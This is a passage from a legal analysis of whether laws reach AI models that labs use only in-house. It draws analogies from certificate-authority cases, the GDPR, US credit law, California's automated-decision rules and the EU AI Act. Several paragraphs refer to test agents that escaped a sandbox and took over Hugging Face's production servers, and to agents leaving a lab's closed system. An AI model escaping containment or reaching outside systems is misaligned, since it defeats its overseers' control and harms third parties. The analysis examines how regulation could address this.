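Public certificate authorities get no such freedom, even for certificates they rarely use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, applies its rules to any certificate technically capable of issuing website certificates. In July 2026 the Chrome team told a Spanish certificate authority, Firmaprofesional (2026), that six certificates "capable of validating" to its trusted root broke Chrome's rules, and Firmaprofesional then found a seventh. The Chrome team set a cut-off date of 30 September for the root, and Firmaprofesional decided to give up the root's place in browsers without asking for an exemption.

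### Trustwave, 2012

Some companies inspect their employees' encrypted web traffic to catch malware or leaks. A device between the employee and the website, known as a man-in-the-middle, decrypts the traffic and shows the employee's browser a substitute certificate in the website's name. The browser accepts the substitute if the company has installed its own private root certificate on the employee's computer.

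Trustwave, an American security company that was also a public certificate authority, sold one customer an intermediate certificate that browsers already trusted, which let the customer skip that step. According to Trustwave's account, now published under the name LevelBlue, the certificate was for a system to prevent data leaks on a private corporate network. Trustwave says it audited the customer's security and that special hardware held the private key so that nobody could extract it.

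Trustwave disclosed the arrangement itself on 26 January 2012, when it posted a notice that it would revoke certificates issued for this purpose and described the practice as common among its peers. A week later, Appelbaum (2012) drew attention to the notice in a post to a security mailing list, *the CA sub-CA smoking gun*.

In *Remove Trustwave Certificate(s) from trusted root certificates*, a user called mozilla_bugzilla asked Mozilla to stop trusting Trustwave altogether. Trustwave replied that its audit had checked that nobody could carry the device to another network. The user pointed out that nobody would need to move it, because a network engineer could route other people's traffic through it. Trustwave's outside auditor hadn't examined this risk, since the audit covered how Trustwave issued the certificate but not how the customer used it.

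Mozilla distrusted the certificate and an earlier version of it, but kept Trustwave's roots. It also wrote to every authority in its programme (Wilson, 2012, *Mozilla Communication*), banning this use of publicly trusted certificates "regardless of whether it is in a closed and controlled environment". Authorities had until 27 April to revoke any such certificates and destroy the hardware holding the keys. This was in effect an amnesty. If Mozilla had removed Trustwave, the one company that came forward, others would have had good reason to stay quiet.

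Certificate authorities could answer the letter by saying that their customers' contracts forbade interception. Stephen Schultze objected on Mozilla's security policy mailing list that Mozilla couldn't enforce those contracts and might not know what they contained.

### ANSSI, 2013

ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, ran a root certificate for government websites. A subordinate authority at the French Treasury created an intermediate certificate and installed it in a device that inspected encrypted traffic on a private network. SecurityWeek quotes ANSSI as attributing this to human error during work to strengthen the finance ministry's security.

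Google discovered unauthorised certificates for several of its domains late on 3 December 2013 and traced them to ANSSI, according to Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013). ANSSI told Google that people on the network knew about the inspection. It also maintained that the mistake had no consequences for public security, but Google called it a serious breach. Chrome blocked the intermediate certificate immediately, and on 12 December Google decided to limit ANSSI's certificates in Chrome to .fr and 12 domains belonging to French overseas territories. Mozilla imposed a similar limit.

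In the comments on Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013), a reader asked how anyone could inspect encrypted traffic without such certificates. Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's certificate programme, answered that organisations could create their own root certificate and install it on the systems in their network. The Treasury could have done this to inspect the same traffic with the same device, and the browser makers' rules wouldn't have applied.

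### CNNIC and MCS Holdings, 2015

CNNIC, which manages China's .cn domain, was also a certificate authority that almost all browsers trusted. In March 2015 it issued an intermediate certificate without technical limits to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. According to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015), CNNIC labelled it a test certificate, made it valid for 23 days and had MCS agree to issue certificates only for MCS's own domains. MCS wanted to run tests before building a secure system for a longer-lived certificate. CNNIC gave it no guidance on storing the private key, so MCS put the key in what it thought was its most secure device, a firewall that could intercept encrypted traffic.

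According to MCS's explanation, relayed by An Yin (2015) for CNNIC, an engineer then used Chrome to browse the internet from a PC in MCS's lab over the weekend. The firewall automatically made certificates for the sites the engineer visited, and Chrome reported the misuse to Google. Chrome could recognise the false certificates because it stored information about which keys Google's sites should use. Google found out because its software was running inside MCS's lab, and it might never have known if the engineer had visited only other companies' sites.

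CNNIC's *Clarification on some media's claim* (2015) defended the incident as internal tests in a laboratory, "a protected environment". Google agreed that there was no sign that the certificate had been used outside MCS's test network. But Langley's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2015) noted that the firewall had "the full authority of a public CA". Google blocked the certificate and announced on 1 April that its products would stop recognising CNNIC's roots, with a temporary exception for existing certificates. Mozilla decided to reject any CNNIC certificate dated 1 April 2015 or later until CNNIC had repeated the full application process.

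By then Mozilla had dealt with Schultze's objection. Since May 2014 its policy had required authorities either to build technical limits into each intermediate certificate or to disclose it publicly and have it audited. CNNIC had done neither, and argued that a contract was enough for a test. Mozilla disagreed, but admitted that an audit might have missed the certificate. None of the 23 days fell within an audit period, and the rules required auditors to sample only a small share of certificates.

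### Use and reach

As far as anyone knows, the holder in each of these cases used the certificate only on its own network. The browser makers acted because millions of computers that the holder didn't control would also have accepted the certificates. A locked room or a contract therefore couldn't make the system closed. A private root on the same device would have made it closed, because other people's browsers would have rejected its certificates.

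The eIDAS exclusion is weaker on this point. Article 2(2) depends on where people use a service, and MCS's lab test might have qualified for the exclusion until the engineer opened a browser. Recital 21 also considers effects on third parties, but a dangerous certificate has none until somebody misuses it. A law would have to refer to possible effects as well as actual ones to cover the danger in advance.

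A rule based on possible effects could easily become too broad, since someone could use almost any office computer to harm outsiders. Browser makers avoid this problem because software can check almost instantly whether a certificate leads back to a trusted root and which domains it covers. Nobody has a comparably precise test for how an AI model could affect outsiders.

### The example lab under the eIDAS wording

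The example lab's staff and agents use an unreleased model to build its successor. If an AI law exempted models "used exclusively within closed systems" between a defined set of participants, the lab would have a good claim to the exemption. It knows who has an account, and its employees and contractors have all signed agreements. Writing code and running experiments are internal procedures in the ordinary sense. No outsider relies on the model's answers the way a supplier relies on a signature.

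The lab could also cite part of Recital 21, which limits the requirements to services that both are provided to the public and have effects on third parties. The lab provides nothing to the public, so it could argue that effects on outsiders alone aren't enough. It might add that "effects" in a law about signatures means legal effects, such as binding someone to a contract, not damage from an accident.

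A regulator would probably start with the word "exclusively". Once an agent sends a request to another company's server, the lab is arguably no longer using the model only within a closed system, even if no employee approved the request. The regulator could also point out that Recital 21 describes closed systems as having no effect on third parties, so legislators didn't mean to exclude a system that harms them. The agreements also bind people rather than agents, and CNNIC's contract with MCS similarly didn't stop the firewall from making certificates for Google.

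The successor is harder to classify because, if the lab releases it, outsiders will depend on work that the first model did inside the closed system. A regulator could compare this to a signature that a company creates for its own files and later gives to a supplier as proof. The lab would answer that a factory's internal tools don't become public when the factory sells what they made. This answer fits the text better, because Article 2(2) refers to where a service is used and doesn't mention where its results go. That reading would exempt the use that may matter most to outsiders.

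The lab would probably qualify for the exemption until one of its agents got out of the closed system, and it would decide this itself without telling anyone. Moving the condition about third parties from the recital into the article would help, because courts can use a recital to interpret the article but not to add a requirement to it. The EU AI Act's similar wording on internal processes is also in a recital.

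Mozilla's rule for intermediate certificates might be a better template for a rule that covers the lab. Under a similar rule, the lab would have to either show that technical limits kept its agents from affecting outside systems, or disclose the model to a regulator and accept an independent audit. Contracts and company policies wouldn't count as technical limits. The rule would apply even if the lab called a checkpoint a test version or planned to use it for only 23 days. Mozilla requires public disclosure, but the lab's disclosure could be confidential to protect its research.

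Enforcement would be harder than it was for the browser makers, who could punish CNNIC by withdrawing the public trust its certificates needed to work. A lab that sells nothing can keep using its model whether or not outsiders trust it, so a regulator would need the power to fine the lab or order it to stop.

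## Data law: internal processing of personal data

Europe's data protection authorities can already fine a company over its handling of personal data, or order it to stop, even if nobody outside the company has ever seen the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people the data describe, and a company can harm them by using the data as well as by selling it. Other data laws, in the EU and the United States, apply only when a firm supplies something to outsiders.

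### The GDPR inside a company

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting and using data, as well as disclosing it. Suppose a supermarket analyses its loyalty-card records to predict which customers are about to leave. Even if it keeps the predictions to itself, it is a "controller" because it decides why and how to process the data. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on controllers.

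The supermarket needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. It could ask its customers for consent, or it could rely on its legitimate interests if the customers' interests and rights don't outweigh them. Article 30 requires a record of what the company does with personal data and why, though small firms are partly exempt. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires an impact assessment before it starts. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and set out how the company will reduce the risks. If a high risk would remain, the company must consult the authority before it starts processing. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice.

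The regulation relaxes some requirements for research but still applies to it. The duties begin when a company processes personal data, so keeping the results in-house doesn't postpone them.

The GDPR also lets people find out about internal processing themselves by asking a company what data it holds about them. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Turki also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes that a proposed EU reform would weaken employees' data rights.

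### The household exemption

The GDPR exempts processing by a natural person in the course of a "purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)), such as keeping friends' birthdays in a phone. A company isn't a natural person, so it can't claim this exemption. The directive that preceded the GDPR contained the same exemption, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted narrowly, even for individuals, in *Ryneš* (Case C-212/13, 2014).

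In late 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, used her home computer to set up web pages for parishioners, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003). The pages also described her colleagues, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. The court held that the exemption covered only activities in people's private or family life. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the court as saying this was "clearly not the case" when someone published data on the internet for an "indefinite number of people".

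The Czech data protection office fined František Ryneš over a home security camera, even though he hadn't published its recordings. *Lindqvist*, read alone, might suggest that a person who publishes nothing keeps the exemption. Ryneš had installed the camera after repeated attacks on his family and the windows of their house. It recorded the entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite, and stored the pictures on a hard disk that only he could access. After another attack he gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects, one of whom questioned whether the recording was legal.

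Ryneš lost his argument about the exemption. The court ruled, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that surveillance that covered a public space "even partially" was not purely personal. It was enough that the camera pointed outwards and recorded people who had nothing to do with his household. *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*, a commentary on the case, applies the same narrow reading to the GDPR.

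The ruling didn't require Ryneš to take the camera down. The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014) explains that the law also allowed for his legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. Coverage under data law means that someone has to justify what they are doing, though people who oppose regulating internal AI sometimes treat coverage as a ban.

### Data intermediaries and closed groups

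The EU's *Data Governance Act* (2022) regulates data intermediation services, which are businesses that connect data holders with others who want to use the data. These businesses must notify an authority and stay neutral, so they can't exploit the data for their own purposes. The neutrality requirement has no purpose when a company moves data between its own departments, because no separate parties are sharing data through an intermediary.

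Article 2(11) therefore excludes a service if its only user is a data holder making use of its own data. It also excludes services that several organisations use "in a closed group", and the Spanish government's *Data intermediation services providers* shows that such a group can include suppliers, customers and contractual partners. A carmaker could exchange sensor data with 40 suppliers under this exclusion. In its *Data Governance Act* (2023), the German industry association Bitkom suggests asking whether an undetermined number of people can use the service. If they cannot, the service's providers have none of the Act's duties for intermediaries.

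The phrase "closed group" is open to abuse. A platform could sign a contract with each new customer and argue that its members, however many, formed a closed group of contractual partners. The eIDAS exclusion for closed systems at least requires a defined set of participants.

The EU is now rewriting the exclusion as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to its digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, attributes loopholes to ambiguous wording, notably "closed group". Under its recital, a service would count as closed if only a closed group of companies used it and only the group, not the provider, could admit others.

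But the May text would also make the regime voluntary, because its drafters thought compulsory rules had imposed unnecessary costs on a young market. Providers that registered and met the requirements could use an official label, and those that broke the rules could lose it. The exclusion now frees closed services from legal duties, but under the May text it would keep them from getting the label. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that mandatory registration was supposed to back the label with enforceable obligations.

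The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A draft report in Parliament contains further rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The 2022 exclusion applies until a new law replaces it.

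### Credit reports and a lender's own score

Coverage under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 also depends on whether information is supplied to others. According to a staff report from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the Act regulates consumer reporting agencies, which compile information about people for lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. Someone who is refused a loan because of a false entry in a report may never have dealt with the agency that wrote it. The Act lets them see their file and dispute mistakes.

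A firm is a consumer reporting agency only if it regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to furnish reports to third parties. The definition of a report excludes one that contains only the firm's own "transactions or experiences" with the consumer, according to Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). Companies under common ownership can generally share that information among themselves, as OpenJurist's *15 USC 1681a* shows.

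Suppose a bank scores each customer on their past payments to it and uses the score only for its own lending. The score isn't a consumer report. The bank can also tell another lender that a customer paid it late without becoming a reporting agency, but it could become one if it regularly sold reports that included information from other lenders. If the bank refuses someone a loan because of a report it bought from an agency, it must tell them so, even though it used the report internally.

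The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 closes part of this gap. It prohibits lenders from discriminating against an applicant in any aspect of a credit transaction because of race, sex, religion or certain other characteristics. A lender that built its own scoring software and never showed it to anyone must still comply. The Act clearly covers deliberate discrimination, but regulators and litigants have disagreed about how far it covers a neutral score that produces unequal results.

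A lender must also give a rejected applicant specific reasons, or tell them how to get the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The applicant thus learns something about a tool the lender uses only in-house. Unlike with a reporting agency, though, they have no right to inspect and correct the lender's file.

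This pair of laws is a fair reason not to judge any one statute by its gaps. A law about suppliers can safely omit internal use if another law covers what the firm does with its own tools. In lending, the second law works because every refused applicant knows about the refusal.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has extended its privacy law further into companies' internal operations. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the new rules on 22 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). The rules protect "consumers", which the state's privacy law defines as California residents, so they also cover a company's own staff who live in the state. The law does not apply to most small businesses.

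One set of duties in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) applies to companies that use technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan, a home, medical care or a job. These decisions also include pay, promotion, dismissal and the allocation of work, so a company that lets its own software decide which employees to promote is covered, even though it has no customers for the software. It must notify the people concerned, explain the decision if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

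A company can avoid these duties by keeping a person in charge of the decision. That person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently. The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), would also have covered software that substantially helped a human decide.

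Companies must also carry out a risk assessment before they start certain activities, such as selling personal information or systematically monitoring employees and using software to infer how well they work. They need one before using personal information to train a system intended for significant decisions or facial recognition, so the duty applies while the system is still being built.

In the assessment, the company must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits, and it can't describe the purpose of the processing in terms as vague as "to improve our services". Someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead must approve the assessment. If a change makes the risks worse, the company must update the assessment within 45 days.

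The privacy agency will find out about all this slowly. Companies don't have to file anything about assessments from 2026 and 2027 until 1 April 2028, and then only an executive's sworn statement and information such as the number of assessments and the categories of data. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, and the company then has 30 days to provide them, but officials have to know enough to ask for them.

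The 2024 draft rules covered AI models more directly, requiring an assessment before a company used personal information to train AI that was *capable* of certain uses, including generating text. The California Privacy Protection Agency's board removed the references to AI after heavy lobbying by business groups and others, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. The agency explained that it no longer needed a definition of AI. Under the final rule on training, whether a company needs an assessment depends on what it intends to do with the system. A lab that trains a general model and intends it only for coding would therefore not need an assessment under that rule, even if the model could also screen job applicants.

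### What the example lab would owe

Where these laws cover internal use, they do so because it affects an identifiable person, such as a customer in a database, a passer-by, a loan applicant or an employee. The condition about the rights of natural persons in Recital 97 of the EU AI Act is based on a similar idea.

If the example lab were in California and let its unreleased model choose which job applicants to hire, it would have to assess the risks first and notify the applicants. It would also need an assessment if it used the model to rate its engineers from recordings of their daily work. These duties would be the same for a far weaker model. If the lab only used its agents to design a successor, it might have no duties under these rules, because source code and experimental results usually contain little personal information.

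The GDPR would cover more of what the lab does. Training text contains information about many people, and collecting it counts as processing. A lab established in the EU would need a legal basis, a record of the processing and probably an impact assessment before it trained the model, whether or not it planned a release. White reports that the member states' position on the omnibus clarifies the legal basis for AI training. But the GDPR applies to a company established outside the EU mainly when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. An American lab that sells nothing could argue that it does neither. The GDPR's territorial limits might then have much the same effect for that lab as an in-house exemption.

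Even a lab covered by the GDPR would be assessing the wrong danger, because Article 35 is limited to risks that come from processing personal data. It defines those risks broadly, as risks to people's "rights and freedoms", but an agent could exploit a flaw in a hospital's software and shut down its servers without reading any patient data. In the Hugging Face breach, the exposed login credentials may well have been personal data, but the agents' control of the production servers would have been just as serious even if no credentials had been exposed.

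Copying the rules that depend on supply would leave out even more. A law modelled on the Fair Credit Reporting Act would not cover the lab's model, and an exclusion for affiliates could let the lab share it with sister companies. The Council's new test for closed groups would be hard to apply, because the lab both provides the model and decides who joins the group. The lab's power to give contractors access would count against it only if a regulator treated the lab as the provider rather than as the group.

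A drafter could still follow the GDPR in requiring a company to assess the risks before it starts and to consult an authority if it can't reduce them enough. California's requirement that a named decision-maker approve the assessment would also be easy to adopt. But the 45 days California allows for updating an assessment would be too long. METR estimated that internal models are two months ahead of public ones on average, so a lab could use a changed model for most of that lead before it had to reconsider the risks.

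The drafter would also need a substitute for personal data, from which a company can tell in advance whom its processing might affect. Before its July test, OpenAI had no list of potential victims that included Hugging Face. Ryneš didn't know who would walk past his house either, but he knew where his camera pointed. A lab could similarly state which outside systems its agents can reach, and assess what they could do there, without predicting who would be harmed. That would not help with a successor model still in training, which can't yet reach anyone.

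## The EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, the example lab would owe duties only where its work involved personal data. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI itself, and its definition of "putting into service" expressly includes a provider's own use. But that definition applies to AI systems, while the duties written for frontier AI apply to general-purpose models and are tied to placing a model on the market. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a lab never releases. The Hugging Face breach has made this disagreement a practical problem for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

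Suppose the example lab is American but has an office in Dublin, and engineers there and in California use the unreleased model and its agents.

### AI systems used in-house

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put an AI system into service in the Union, wherever those providers are established. Under Article 3(11), a provider does this by supplying the system for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". "Supply" normally involves two parties, but here it has to include a firm that supplies itself, or the words "own use" would have no effect. Pistillo takes "supply" to mean making the system available. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, putting into service happens when an end user first uses the product in the Union. For the example lab, that would be the day an engineer in Dublin first gave the agents a task.

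Article 3(11) also requires that the use match the system's "intended purpose". Under the Act, regulators must identify that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A lab might never write instructions for a tool that only its own staff use. Pistillo argues that if a provider intends to use a system internally, internal use is the system's intended purpose.

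Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, so a Dublin office that uses a system qualifies even if colleagues in California built it.

The Act might apply even if the lab let only its Californian staff use the agents and sent the results to Dublin. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used inside it, and Pistillo argues that research results shared with European staff could count. A regulator might go further and treat the agents' code as output used in the Union whenever a product containing it goes on sale there. But then the Act would cover almost any foreign company that programs with AI and exports to Europe, so a court would probably look for a limit. It could find one in Recital 22, which refers to output *intended* for use in the Union and so would not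 cover an escaped agent's attack on a server in Paris.

Coverage of the system has little effect by itself. The Act bans a few uses of AI, places most of its requirements on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and requires some systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Agents that write code and run experiments would usually fall into none of these groups. If the lab used its model to choose job applicants, that system would be high-risk. However, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027. For the example lab, coverage of the system matters mainly because it may bring the model under the Act as well.

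### Why models are different

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The example lab used 20 times this amount to train its model and 8 times this amount to train the model's more efficient successor.

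These duties would suit the example lab well, but for models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only *placing on the market*. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary published by Huxiu, Zhang Ying argues that these definitions make every duty on models depend on market placement. The models that escaped during the summer were in internal tests, so it is debatable whether any of the duties applied. Zhang attributes the problem to legislators who pictured a finished, static model.

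Pistillo suggests, more tentatively than in the rest of the analysis, that legislators may have left models out of the wording simply because they saw no need to mention them. According to Recital 97, a model only becomes an AI system when other components, such as a user interface, are added. A file of weights is of little use by itself, so a company that "puts a model into service" is really putting a system into service.

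One way to cover the example lab's model would be to read "placing on the market" broadly. Under Article 3(10), a company need only supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity" for distribution or use on the Union market, whether or not anyone pays for it. The Blue Guide equates commercial activity with a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation uses a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act worked the same way, the lab would place its model on the market by giving the Dublin engineers access for their work.

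Pistillo sets out this reading but doubts it. People don't ordinarily say that a company has marketed something it uses only internally, and the reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The difference in wording between the definitions also seems deliberate, since one refers to use "on the Union market" and the other only to use "in the Union".

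The broad reading has some official support. Pistillo points out that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a model used for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. Recital 97 exempts some internal processes, so the example plausibly refers only to the rest. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office has therefore signalled that it may treat a model as placed on the market without a sale or release, although a court could disagree.

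### Integration into a system

Pistillo finds another argument, based on Recital 97, more persuasive. Under that recital, when a provider integrates its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties on models apply in addition to those on systems.

The example lab gives its model tools, permissions and computing power, which together make an AI system. The lab puts that system into service when the Dublin engineers start using it. Under Recital 97, the lab has then placed the model on the market, so Article 55 applies. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and expect it to cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company, because a model needs to connect to other software to do useful work. One example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini models, which Google has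 used to make its data centres more efficient and to speed up the training of those models.

Article 2(1)(a) covers internal systems built on narrow, weaker models, and Pistillo also argues that if it didn't cover those built on general-purpose models, the Act would supervise the less dangerous tools but not the most capable ones. That result would be strange but possible, since other commentators have called the duties on models a "light" version of those on systems.

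### The exemption in Recital 97

The sentence after the one on integration helps the lab. It contains the exemption for purely internal processes discussed in Section 1, which holds only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect the rights of natural persons. If both conditions are met, the duties on models should "in any case" not apply. That phrase suggests that the exemption covers even a model that the provider has integrated into a system.

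The lab sells no access to its model, but it may well sell the successor. The Act doesn't define "essential", so it is unclear whether the agents' work would then qualify. On a narrow view, a process is essential only if the service would stop without it, as it might if a model screened every customer's request. The agents would not be essential on this view, because human engineers could have designed the successor more slowly. On a broader view, the process that produced a product is essential to it. This view is easier to defend now that OpenAI's agents work three workdays for each one its researchers work. The Act also sets no date on which to judge, and the lab might not decide to sell the successor until long after the agents began.

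The condition about people's rights has a similar weakness to the eIDAS wording on closed systems, because it seems to depend on whether the use affects anyone, not whether it could. It also covers only natural persons, so the lab would not lose its exemption if agents took over a company's servers, unless they also affected somebody's personal data or another individual right.

Under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potentially serious effects. Since this sentence directly follows the exemption, it appears intended to deny the exemption to the most capable models. If so, the exemption would be irrelevant to frontier labs and would mainly benefit companies with general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

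A regulator might read "always" more broadly and argue that systemic-risk models are covered even if no one ever places them on the market. The lab could answer that "relevant" obligations are only those whose own conditions are met. It could also cite the next sentence in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used before market placement for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping. A model outside that definition can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. It therefore seems safer to read "always" as meaning only that the lab can't use the internal-process exemption if integration has placed the model on the market.

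The lab could also dispute the systemic-risk label. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* shows that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk with a significant impact on the Union market that can spread "at scale across the value chain". An unreleased model has no customers and arguably no value chain. However, the definition covers foreseeable harm to public safety as well as harm due to a model's reach. A flaw in the unreleased model could also spread if the lab sold a successor that inherited it.

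### How much a recital can do

The decisive step in the argument that the Act covers the lab's model depends on a recital, and recitals aren't binding. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help to interpret a rule but can't itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998) it held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from a law's articles.

Pistillo uses this case law against a different passage. Recital 109 appears to excuse anyone who uses a model for scientific research, whereas Article 2(6) requires the model to have been developed for that purpose too. Pistillo concludes that the article prevails over the recital. A lab could make the same objection to the integration argument. If Article 2(1)(a) covers only models on the market, a recital can't extend it to a model used only in-house.

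The best reply is that Recital 97 interprets an unclear phrase without departing from it. "Use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity" could describe an engineer in Dublin using a model at work, and the recital confirms that it does. But this reply depends on at least part of the broad reading that Pistillo doubts, so the integration argument is less independent of that reading than it first appears. A court might be especially reluctant to accept the argument if the lab faced a large fine.

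The weakness of recitals could also hurt the lab. The lab would need the exemption for internal processes only if a court decided that Article 2(1)(a) covered the model. It would then struggle to rely on the exemption, which appears only in Recital 97.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's earlier version, treats internal deployment as a clear trigger in one place but calls the question open in another. "Open" is the better description for models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover what they keep in-house. That is good advice for a lab's lawyers, because the AI Office has a respectable argument that it does, though the Office could lose.

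### Scientific research and product development

The example lab's agents do only research, so if the Act otherwise covers the lab, it might rely on Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

Pistillo reads the exclusion narrowly, as covering only systems and models that the provider developed specifically for scientific research and uses for nothing else. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research and keeps other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research. On this reading, the exclusion would not cover a general model that a lab trains and uses to build its next product.

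The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the chemicals regulation with the limit of one tonne a year described in Section 1. REACH has a separate category for research related to developing a product or improving its production. The European Chemicals Agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. Pistillo infers that this kind of research differs from scientific research in its scale and purpose.

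Applied to AI, this would protect the model organisms described in Section 1 and much interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. For example, OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to GPT-2's and forced most of their weights to zero so that researchers could follow the computation. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently, or fixing weaknesses in current products through further training, would count as product-oriented. Most of the work done by the example lab's agents seems to be of that kind.

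Scale is the weaker part of the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is one of the largest machines ever built, and some 3,000 people signed the paper announcing that one of its experiments had found the Higgs boson, yet nobody would call this work product development. Size can matter under REACH because the regulation specifies a quantity, whereas the AI Act specifies none for research.

A lab would also argue that a court should take its definition of scientific research from the GDPR rather than from chemicals law. Recital 159 of the GDPR calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded research, which fits the example lab fairly well. The AI Act's requirement of a "sole" purpose and the contrast in its Recital 25 would still count against the lab, but the GDPR's definition would make the case much closer.

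Purpose is a better test because Recital 25 makes the same distinction, but it can be hard to apply. Suppose the lab's agents discover a new way for models to learn. The lab publishes it as basic science and uses it in a commercial model a year later. It isn't obvious when the research became product-oriented, or whether it was from the start.

The wording of Article 2(6) also leaves companies room to avoid the Act. It refers to systems *or* models, so Pistillo asks what happens when a company builds a research-only system around a general-purpose model. If that were enough to qualify for the exclusion, the example lab could do so by putting its model behind a separate interface for researchers.

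### Work before deployment

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo distinguishes this from Article 2(6), which concerns research that people do *with* a model. Article 2(8) would cover a lab's work training a model but not that model's work on a successor.

On this view, internal deployment ends the exclusion, just as release does. A checkpoint that the Dublin engineers relied on every day would no longer be excluded, even if training continued in California. It is less clear how much of the earlier work Article 2(8) covers. Pistillo lists planning, the main training run and further training after it, and concludes that the exclusion might cover all of these or only some.

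The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested. OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) excluded its prototype from the Act, unless research use by a few staff already counted as putting it into service in the Union. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had designed its sandbox to isolate the test from the real world. It would be odd if a test came under the Act only because the containment failed, though that reading may be the most favourable to a regulator. GPT-5.6 Sol is a simpler case, because OpenAI had released it.

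### Closing the Dublin office

The example lab could avoid most of these arguments by cancelling its Dublin engineers' accounts. It would then have no deployer and no use of its own in the Union. The AI Office could no longer rely on integration either, because the lab would not be putting the system into service in the Union. The clause about output would remain, but it applies to AI systems, not to general-purpose models.

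That precaution is easy for a company whose researchers mostly work in California. It might not always work, since Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union" and "on the Union market". For instance, the lab's agents might run on rented computers in Sweden while everyone directing them is in San Francisco.

Large labs generally sell other models in Europe, so the Act applies to them as companies, but this doesn't by itself make each of their unreleased models subject to it. If a lab plans to release a model in the Union, however, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including the time before release. For example, if a lab uses a model internally for two months and then sells it in Europe, the duty covers those two months.

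The uncertainty is therefore greatest for models that a lab never releases in Europe. But a lab may not know in advance which models those will be. It could plan to sell a model, find in testing that it is too dangerous, and keep it for research instead. The AI Office might then have a weaker claim to supervise that model than one safe enough to sell.

### The Code of Practice

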